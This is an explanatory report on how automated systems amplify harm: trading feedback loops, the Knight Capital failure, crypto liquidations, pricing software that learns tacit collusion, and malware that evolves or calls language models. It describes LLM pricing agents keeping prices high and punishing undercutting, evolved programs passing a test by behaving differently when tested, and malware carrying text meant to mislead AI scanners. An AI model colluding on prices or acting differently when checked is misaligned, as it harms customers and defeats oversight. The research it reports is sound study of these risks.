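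These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most of them concern what first pushed prices down, and a feedback loop amplifies a fall whatever started it. One detail counts against blaming the fund's sale alone. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* summarised the regulators' preliminary findings, which included a firm that only sold from 2:32 to 2:51. If that was the fund, its program was still selling more than five minutes after the pause, while the price was rising. In that case, the same selling rule operated in both the crash and the recovery, and the difference was whether other traders were willing to buy.

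### Knight Capital, a failure inside one firm

Two years later a trading program cost its owner far more, without a loop between firms. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, received 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes its software turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million closing both positions.

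The cause was old code, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg without it.

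In July 2012 Knight wrote a new function and activated it with the same switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it had no way to detect that the customers already had their shares.

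Knight had several chances to catch the fault. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened, each with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The SEC penalised Knight under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

A working order router adapts, since it stops when it receives confirmation that an order is complete. Knight's accident happened because that feedback was missing, but in May 2010 the feedback was present and made the crash worse. Knight could have found its fault by testing one program on one server. To reproduce the 2010 crash, a tester would have needed the fund's program, the high-frequency traders' programs and the arbitrageurs all operating together in a nervous market.

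### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have built the selling half of the loop into their rules. Most of the betting is in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that customers buy with a small deposit and a lot of borrowed money. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the position after a fall of about 9%. If the price drops 12% before the software can sell, the loss is $1,200, and somebody else has to cover the $200 that the deposit doesn't.

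The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found that some crypto firms let customers hold positions 150 times the size of their deposit. Stock-index futures in Chicago allow about 10 to 15 times. At 150 times, a 0.67% fall in price wipes out the deposit. According to the BIS's *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, crypto firms usually don't guarantee any warning before they sell a customer's position.

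On 10 October 2025, after sudden news about tariffs, crypto prices fell sharply within half an hour and set off the largest wave of forced sales on record. The BIS put direct losses at $19 billion or more, according to Payment Expert (2026). That figure may overstate the losses, because news reports at the time gave about the same sum as the total size of the positions that exchanges had closed, and a customer's loss on a position that is mostly borrowed money is much smaller than the position.

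When forced sales can't raise enough to cover the losses, an exchange draws on an insurance fund and then closes the positions of customers who are winning. Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra calculates that the exchange's formula took $45 million to $51.7 million more of winning customers' profits than it needed to.

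Because Hyperliquid's records are public, Garcia Seuma could measure the loop gain during the crash. In the worst half hour, each 1% fall in the price of bitcoin forced about $59 million of sales, which lowered the price by a further 0.2%. The gain was therefore about 0.2, up from 0.03 the day before, and the formula gives a total only 1.24 times the first shock. A cruder method, which compares all forced sales after the crash began ($733 million) with those in the first half hour ($644 million), gives a gain of 0.12. This is probably too low, because software can complete many rounds of selling within half an hour and the method counts them all as part of the initial shock.

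At least on Hyperliquid, the record crash was far from a runaway loop, partly because the exchange has a fund that takes over failing positions without selling them on the open market. The fund absorbed 63% of forced sales, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. The effect was similar to that of the five-second pause in Chicago, because sales that never reach the market can't push the price down. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a fund would show a higher gain. The measurement also leaves out the loop between exchanges, where a forced sale on one lowers the price on all of them. Nobody has measured the gain for the whole crypto market, which could have been well above 0.2.

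Garcia Seuma also tested whether the loop gain can serve as a warning, using seven crypto crashes from 2022 to 2025. If it could, a higher gain before a fall would have been followed by larger amplification. The data showed no such relationship, even though the test had a better than 95% chance of detecting one. The most visible change during the crashes was a drop in the number of willing buyers. On Hyperliquid, the effect of a sale on the price rose three- to ninefold on average. The model explains well how a loop amplifies a shock, but a regulator could not have used it to predict these crashes from data available beforehand.

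A slower version of the loop appeared in government bonds in March 2026. After war broke out in the Middle East, the yield on two-year UK government bonds rose by a percentage point as their prices fell. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy bonds sold some of them, which made the fall worse. They cut their net borrowing against UK bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The record does not describe the selling as automated, and the market kept working throughout. Borrowed money can evidently drive such a loop even when people make the decisions. Automation makes the loop faster, and in October 2025 that speed left customers no time to find more cash before the software sold their positions.

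### Whether learning traders make crashes likelier

All the programs described so far followed rules that somebody had written. Trading software that learns could raise the loop gain in a new way. If many firms train similar models on similar data, the models may come to hold the same investments and sell them at the same signal, so that a given fall triggers more selling. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes this possibility, and adds that the same technology could make markets more efficient. (Learning programs can also keep prices too high, which is a separate problem.)

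As of March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, including agents, in a way that would threaten the financial system as a whole. It expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use much more of it, and asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets. In April the Bank said it was testing for "herding" that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). This is more suitable than checking each firm's model separately, because the programs that traded fastest in 2010 would have passed any such check.

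Automation has usually made markets work better, which is the best argument against worrying about automated trading. When the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in 2003, computer trading increased and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies' shares. High-frequency traders in US shares have earned about three quarters of a cent per $100 traded, roughly a seventh of what traditional market makers earned, so investors pay less for someone to take the other side of a trade. Even in the 2010 crash, high-frequency traders and market makers were net buyers for part of the fall.

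This evidence mostly describes ordinary days. Automated buyers are normally plentiful and cheap to trade with, so a sale moves the price very little, which keeps the loop gain low. But these buyers have no duty to stay, and in the E-mini almost all the buy orders had gone by 2:45:28. Average trading costs can therefore fall for years without the worst few minutes becoming any safer. It is unknown whether learning programs would stay longer than older ones. A more capable program might recognise a forced sale and buy at the low price, which would slow the fall. It might also learn to sell before others do, and if many programs learned that, the buyers would disappear sooner.

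## How pricing bots run away or learn to keep prices high

Pricing software can also do harm by pushing prices up in two ways. Two fixed rules can multiply each other's output until the price is absurd, or programs that learn from their profits can settle on prices above the competitive level. Runaway prices are easy to spot and do little harm because hardly anybody pays them, but every customer pays a slightly inflated price, which is much harder to notice.

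### A $23 million book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at over $1.7 million each. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he worked out the cause by checking the page every day. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

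0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

so they rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled about every three days. After n rounds a starting price P has become P × 1.2684ⁿ. Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57 early on, and eight more rounds multiply that by 6.7, which gives the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

Nobody recorded how the spiral began. If it started from a price like the one it fell back to, it needed about 51 days to reach the peak, and for the first few weeks the price would have looked merely high:

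| Rounds (days) | Price of bordeebook's copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | $135 |
| 10 | $1,455 |
| 20 | $15,700 |
| 30 | $169,000 |
| 40 | $1.8 million |
| 50 | $19.7 million |

Each rule made some sense on its own. profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge well above profnath's price. Prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was above one, the same threshold that applies to the loop gain in a market crash. If bordeebook had also undercut by 0.17%, the product would have been just below one and both prices would have drifted down. A maximum price in either program would have ended the spiral, but neither seller seems to have set one. The harm was trivial, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

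### Why sellers might keep prices high

Two shops that sell similar goods both do well if both charge high prices, but each can do better for a while by undercutting the other. The competitive price is the one at which neither shop would gain by changing its own price alone (a Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge. Prices can stay above the competitive level if each shop expects that cutting its price would start a price war.

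Suppose each shop earns 10 per round at the high price, a shop that undercuts earns 14 in that round, and both earn 6 per round ever after because the other shop retaliates. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it high is worth more when

δ > (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5

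so patient sellers can sustain high prices and impatient ones can't. Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that rest on a threat like this, and call it tacit if the sellers never communicate. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so tacit collusion usually escapes it.

### How Q-learning works

In Q-learning, a program learns which actions work well through trial and error, with no prior knowledge of the market. It keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. In a pricing program, the state might be the prices both sellers charged in the last round, and the action is the program's next price. The entry Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total profit it will earn, with later profit discounted, if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on.

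After each round the program changes one entry, the one for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, s′ is the state the round led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in that state's row. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. For example, if α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest entry in the new row is 5.20, the bracket is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24. The entry rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24 ≈ 5.04.

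The second term in the bracket can make the table reflect a threat that nobody programmed. A price cut raises π immediately, but if the other program tends to respond with its own cut, the market moves to a state where all the entries are lower, and this lowers the estimate for cutting the price.

To fill in the table, the program also has to try prices that look bad, so it picks a price at random in some rounds. In the rest, it picks the price with the highest entry in the table. The share of random rounds shrinks over time.

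### The 2020 experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market. Each sold one product that cost 1 to make and chose among 15 prices. The state was the last pair of prices, so each program's table had 225 rows, one for each possible pair, and 3,375 entries. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.9. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

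They measured the outcome by where average profit fell between the competitive level and the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ was 85% in the main setting and stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. When both programs settled on one price, the most common was 1.78, about a fifth above the competitive price.

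High profit alone doesn't prove collusion, because programs that had failed to learn might also charge too much. The researchers therefore forced one program to undercut the other for one round and let the other respond as it had learned to. In the next round, the other program cut its price by about 13% from 1.78. Prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the undercutting program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both prices fell even lower before recovering. That would not happen if the programs were merely drifting back to their earlier prices, so it is good evidence that they had learned to wage a price war.

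Two further checks support this. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, earned little more than competitive profit. Lowering δ to 0.35, which weakens the threat of a price war, reduced Δ to 16%, and the coarse price grid could account for up to 12 of those 16 percentage points.

### Slow learning and other objections

These programs learn slowly. At the midpoint of the grid, a session took 850,000 rounds on average. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and for much of that time the programs would be charging real customers random prices. Calvano and colleagues reply that profit starts to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation, which takes seconds. They tested how well this training carries over by pairing each trained program with a new partner.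 Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. Δ then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Pre-training therefore shortens the delay, but two firms that train separately should not expect high prices from the first day.

The market was also very simple. Δ was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and it fell below 60% when one seller entered and left at random. The researchers tested these complications one at a time, but real markets have all of them at once. A rival may also cut its price because its costs have fallen, and a program that started a price war each time would lose money.

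The learning method matters more than its settings. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven other standard learning programs against one another in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller takes every customer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB ended near the competitive price. Identical goods don't fully explain this result, because Q-learning still reached a Δ above 77% when Calvano and colleagues made the products perfect substitutes.

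UCB favours options that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. When two UCB programs competed, prices stayed near the maximum allowed. The threat of punishment for undercutting is unlikely to explain this, because UCB learns only from its own profit and ignores the other seller's price. This probably isn't collusion in the economists' sense, although customers pay just as much. A law or test based only on punishment would therefore miss it.

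### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and at least one vendor advertised that its product learned from results. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared the profit margins of stations that adopted such software with those of stations that did not.

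No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so the researchers inferred this from changes in behaviour. Two of them explain the method in a summary for a competition journal (Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). For each station they looked for the week in which its behaviour changed most sharply on each of four measures:

- how many times a day it changed its price
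- how fast it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its price followed shocks to the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price followed the local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

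A simple comparison could still mislead, because well-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and might earn more even without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, and that decision should not depend on how well any one station is run.

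By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, which counts against the idea that the software merely forecast demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software, by almost 40%. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that this increase began only about a year after the whole market had adopted. This delay is roughly what one would expect if the programs had to learn to keep prices high.

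The pattern is hard to explain without some loss of competition, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2020 version used three measures and an eight-week window, classed about 30% of stations as adopters, and estimated the rise at 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. Predicting adoption from local broadband quality instead of brand made the estimated average effect five times as large.

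The mechanism is even less certain. Where all stations had adopted pricing software, they became quicker to match a competitor's price cuts, but not its price rises. This looks consistent with punishment for undercutting, though a station that only wants to maximise today's profit will also partly match a cut. Fast matching could weaken competition even if the software has learned nothing, since a station gains few customers from a cut that its neighbour matches within minutes. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms. No one outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program, which might have let one vendor coordinate their prices.

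Pricing software can also lower prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that it lets rents fall faster in a downturn. He also cites theoretical models in which better forecasts tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when they expect high demand.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period that was the most practical objection to the Q-learning result. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in a market modelled on the one from 2020. Before setting each price, a model received the results of the last 100 rounds and its own notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or who the competitor was. Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level.

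The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The version that repeated that the model should not undermine profitability led to profits close to a monopolist's. The version that pointed out that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. A shopkeeper could write either version in good faith. Asking the model about collusion would not reveal the problem either, since GPT-4 replied that it would not help anyone collude.

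To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model's next price rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Avoiding price wars is therefore part of the reason, though probably a small part. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether the models carry out such a threat. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other seller's next price with its price in the original market. A seller that only maximises current profit lowers its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. Q-learners lowered their prices by 1.3 times the cut, which confirms the 2020 finding by a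 different method. Of nine language models that had instructions but no special training, only one punished the cut.

Most of the others followed crude rules. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, charged well above the monopoly price. When the researchers multiplied all amounts of money by ten, its price fell to about the monopoly level in relative terms. Changing the currency unit gives a seller no reason to change its relative price, so the model was apparently settling on familiar-looking numbers.

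The model that did punish was GPT-5.2, and the two studies differ somewhat in their results for it. Fish and colleagues report that their findings hold for GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu, who used the same instructions and market, found a cartel-like outcome in only two of eight sessions. Average prices were above the monopoly level, but the sellers captured only 27% of the extra profit available to a cartel.

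Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit. Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. Against a program that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish undercutting. Against a program that undercut, it learned to match the cuts. Pairs of models trained against either program could earn almost the full profit of a cartel. Only those trained against the undercutting program ever punished undercutting, and they did so in only four of nine training runs. A regulator would see the same prices and profits whether or not the models punished undercutting.

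Most of these experiments match a program with a copy of itself. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used versions of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and made the sellers differ:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one told to seek quick profit | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
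| A language model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion | 21% |

High prices are fragile in this market, but the jump with three sellers suggests that adding a competitor may not always help. The result fits the German finding that margins rose only where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing. It also suggests that a market is most at risk when all its sellers buy the same pricing product and give it the same goal.

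How a firm connects the model to its market can also affect whether prices stay high. In the experiments of Bichler and colleagues, models that set one price each round and saw the full history of rival prices kept prices high even for identical goods. Models that worked from a summary of past results, and chose only a range of prices with probabilities every 25 rounds, moved toward the competitive price when they faced each other. Such models can also coordinate by dividing markets between them, as language models did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they chose quantities of several goods.

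### Whether more capable software does more of this

Pricing bots don't need great skill to push prices up or keep them high. A table of 3,375 numbers can learn to run a price war, and two multiplications, repeated, can raise the price of a book to $23 million. The least capable language models also overcharge, but they lose profit by doing so. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B set prices so far above the monopoly level that it earned about an eighth of the competitive profit, and a firm would soon stop using such a program.

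More capable models make lasting high prices more practical. GPT-4 reached them within 300 rounds, while Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands, and the one untrained model that punished undercutting in Tran and Yu's test was among the more capable they tried. Fish and colleagues cite a similar finding in a study of human managers, where those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high and the others tended to undercut. They also cite an Andon Labs experiment in which language models that could message each other used the messages to collude.

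But a skilled program can also profit by undercutting a slow one. Bichler and colleagues found that some language models earned more than standard learning programs by charging less, which benefits customers while the gap in skill lasts. Customers got no such benefit when Keppo and colleagues paired two language models of different sizes, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Capability therefore seems to raise the risk mainly when all the sellers have it. The evidence is thin because almost all of it comes from simulated markets with a handful of sellers.

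Even in the worst case, the harm is a steady transfer of money from buyers to sellers, plus some sales lost to the higher price. The figures in the 2020 petrol study imply a normal margin of just under 8 cents a litre, so a 40% rise in the margin adds about 3 cents a litre, or €1.50 on a 50-litre tank. The overcharge doesn't multiply as a worm does, and it is limited by the monopoly price, above which sellers lose more from departing customers than they gain from the rest. It can still add up to a large sum, because it applies to every sale in the market and may continue for years before anyone can show that the price is too high.

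## How malware changes to escape defences

Defenders try to find and delete malware, which is software written to do harm. For decades, their main method has been to recognise copies of programs they have seen before.

Antivirus companies collect samples of malware, find a stretch of bytes that appears in every copy and in no ordinary program, and add this signature to a list. A scanner then searches files or network traffic for the listed signatures. The method is fast, causes few false alarms and suits a worm like Slammer, whose code hardly varied. But a signature matches specific bytes, and different bytes can produce the same behaviour. If a program has 20 places where either of two equivalent instructions would work, it has 2²⁰, or just over a million, versions that behave identically. A signature that spans five of those places matches only one version in 32.

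### Viruses that rewrote themselves

A virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to another program and spreads when somebody runs that program. Some early viruses hid most of their code by encrypting it with a different key in each copy. The short routine that decrypted the code had to stay readable, so antivirus companies used it as the signature. In 1990 an American programmer, Mark Washburn, wrote a virus called 1260 that varied the decryption routine as well, so scanners had no reliable sequence of bytes to look for. He wanted to show antivirus companies that searching for fixed strings would not work for long.

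Researchers call such viruses polymorphic. A programmer using the name Dark Avenger soon released an engine that other people could attach to their own viruses without understanding the technique. Later in the decade, metamorphic viruses rewrote their whole code as they copied themselves, instead of using encryption.

Defenders responded by running suspicious files in a simulated computer until the hidden code appeared, and by watching what programs did. This worked fairly well, because a virus still has to alter other programs to spread, however many times it has changed its form.

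Polymorphic viruses change constantly, but they do not adapt. Each new copy takes a new form at random, whether or not a scanner caught the last one. If a copy happens to have a form that scanners miss, its offspring don't inherit that form, because each of them also changes at random.

In the 2000s, malware writers made most of the changes themselves. Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, released the Netsky worm in February 2004. By June there were about 29 versions, some of which deleted the rival worms Bagle and Mydoom. In 2006, Stration's makers automated this work. A program on their servers generated new variants, up to one every 30 minutes, and infected machines downloaded them. Antivirus companies needed a new signature for each variant.

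### Conficker's changing addresses

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers in more than 190 countries. If a worm gets its instructions from a single web address, defenders can cut off every copy by blocking that address. To avoid this, Conficker used a formula that turned each day's date into a list of 250 meaningless addresses. Every infected machine generated the same list and tried the addresses on it, so the worm's creators needed to register only one of them to send further instructions.

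Researchers reconstructed the formula, and a coalition of security companies and internet registries began claiming the addresses in advance. In March 2009 the worm's creators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, of which each machine tried 500. The coalition now had to block all 50,000. If it missed one, about 1% of the infected machines would try that address that day, and if it missed ten, nearly 10% would try at least one of them. That could be enough to spread an update, because machines running the new version could also pass updates directly to one another. Researchers couldn't use the same channel to shut the worm down, because it accepted only updates that carried its creators' digital signature.

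Conficker's formula for generating domain names depended only on the date. When the worm's authors saw a coalition of defenders blocking those domains, they raised the number generated each day from 250 to 50,000, so the adaptation came from them rather than from the worm. They made little use of the network they had defended. In April 2009, some of the infected machines received a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product, which was minor harm for a worm of that size.

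### Variation and selection

Software can also adapt through natural selection, without an author's help. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and multiply at different rates.

Suppose a scanner deletes half of all copies of a worm in each generation, but only 40% of the copies of a slightly different variant, and the two are otherwise equally good at spreading. The surviving shares are 0.5 and 0.6, so the number of variant copies for each ordinary copy grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per generation. If the variant starts with one copy for every million ordinary ones, it draws level after n generations, where

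1.2ⁿ = 1,000,000

so n = ln 1,000,000/ln 1.2 ≈ 76. Another 25 generations make it about 95 times as common as the original. Nobody has to intend this, and the variant contains no plan for avoiding the scanner. It is simply what remains after the scanner has deleted more of everything else.

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray showed with a simulation called Tierra that self-copying programs can evolve ways to exploit and resist one another. He placed one program, 80 instructions long, in a simulated computer and let its copies compete for memory and processor time. The simulation changed bits at random and deleted old and faulty programs when memory filled up. Ray set no other goal. Shorter programs appeared and spread because they took less time to copy. Some programs, 45 instructions long, had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites became common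 until hosts that could resist them spread.

A later system, Avida, produced something much closer to malware that evades a scanner. Charles Ofria, one of its designers, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off and then began to rise again. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. Ofria replaced the fixed inputs with random ones, which helped but did not solve the problem, because programs that used their faster method only some of the time could still pass by luck.

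Ofria's programs were far simpler than any commercial software, so selection can evidently defeat a fixed test even when the programs have very little capability. But selection needs heritable variation and many generations, and real malware has mostly had neither. Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that a random change often left a working program, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. Slammer made exact copies, and polymorphic viruses vary but don't pass on the form that worked. Outbreaks are also short. Slammer's growth from one infected machine to 75,000 was equivalent to about 16 doublings, far fewer than the 76 generations in the example. The experiments by Hintze and by Cicala and colleagues show small self-copying programs evolving, but in artificial settings that supply the variation and the time.

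Malware as a whole comes closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions if one counts the people who copy it. Agobot's author released the source code of this 2000s worm family, and other people turned it into several thousand variants. More recently, people have copied text that is placed inside malware to mislead AI-based security scanners. Markovic (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* that researchers traced one such text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed criminal use. People copy the techniques that work, and the rest disappear. Because people make the changes deliberately, each change is much more likely to be an improvement than a random mutation is, but malware can change no faster than people can modify it.

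Some researchers expect selection to act on AI systems in general. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) observes that competing developers produce many systems with different features, and that competition decides which features become common. In nature, selection often favours selfish traits, meaning those that spread an organism's own genes at others' expense. Hendrycks argues that AI agents may likewise persist better if they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, so the most successful ones will probably have undesirable traits. If such agents were also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

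The traits that selection favours depend on who does the selecting. Developers and customers choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and farm animals are tamer than their wild ancestors. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore holds only if competition is strong enough that people keep copying systems with traits they don't want. The argument is simpler for malware, because defenders delete what they recognise and the rest survives. This favours evasion at any level of intelligence, but evasive changes can accumulate only if the software passes them on.

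### Malware that queries a language model

Language models can also vary malware, since they can rewrite a program and usually leave it working. Since 2025, several malware families have sent requests to a model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first ones the group had found and marked each as experimental or in use. The February 2026 edition added another family, and the May 2026 edition examined one that targets Android phones. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, analysed another for Cisco Talos, the research group of a network equipment company.

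| Malware | What the language model does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Russian state-backed hackers used it against Ukraine in 2025 |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for more passwords and keys | In use in 2025 |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental, and unable to compromise a device |
| PromptLock | Writes the ransomware's scripts as it runs | Research prototype |
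| HONESTCUE | Writes code that fetches the next piece of malware | Probably a trial by one person or a small group |
| PROMPTSPY | Interprets the phone's screen and chooses where to tap | Google found no app containing it in its Play store |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Picks the next action from a fixed menu | No confirmed use |

PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG, was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. While posing as an image generator, it sent prompts to an open-weight model, ran the commands that came back and sent the results to the attackers. The prompts were fixed, and an ordinary programmer could have written the commands into the malware in advance. The model mainly varied the wording of the commands, which makes a signature harder to write. As Google describes it, the malware never sent the results of a command back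 to the model, so it was closer to a polymorphic virus than to an adaptive system.

PROMPTFLUX was the most direct descendant of the viruses of the 1990s. One version was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its entire source code every hour, and the malware also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. Each new version would have started from the previous one, so copies could in principle have inherited changes, as Lewontin's conditions require. But a version that happened to escape detection would have lasted only an hour before the next rewrite. In at least one sample the author had switched off the self-rewriting function, and Google disabled the accounts behind the malware before it did any known harm.

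PromptLock went furthest in automating an attack. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, and researchers at New York University then said that it was theirs. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains written instructions for a model but no ready-made malicious code. An open-weight model surveys the computer, writes the attack code and composes an extortion note to suit the victim. The code differs each time, and the program's next step depends on what it finds on the computer, so the attack adapts through the model's reasoning. The prototype worked in several test environments, but without a security team trying to stop it. Raz and colleagues also recorded the activity such an attack causes, so that defenders can look for that behaviour when the code has no stable signature.

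PROMPTSPY adapts by sending Gemini a description of the phone's screen and converting the reply into taps and swipes, so the same program can work on phones with different menus. It still has human operators, who can restart it remotely and replace its Gemini API keys.

Malware normally takes orders from a server that defenders can find and block. CLOSEDQUORUM, like Conficker's daily list, is a way around this problem. It has no such server and instead asks up to four commercial AI models what to do next, then takes the action with the most votes. Cisco's researchers could read the whole decision procedure in the code, but they never saw a full run because the copy in public circulation had dummy access keys. The malware also depends on AI companies that can cancel its keys, much as internet registries could claim an address on Conficker's list.

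Malware that uses an AI model to vary its code can acquire a new and rather distinctive signature, because its files may contain instructions to the model and the addresses of AI providers. Cisco's search tool looks for both in suspicious files.

### How much the language models add

Sceptics can point out that attackers still do most harm with ordinary tools and that people still direct them. Most of the families in the table were experiments, and the two that Google marked as in use did little that conventional malware can't. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that it had seen no state-backed hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. In May, it found that attackers most often used language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Some also used models to write harmless filler code that disguised their malware before they released it. LONGSTREAM,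 for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. In CANFAIL, the model's comments identified which blocks of code did nothing, which helped analysts.

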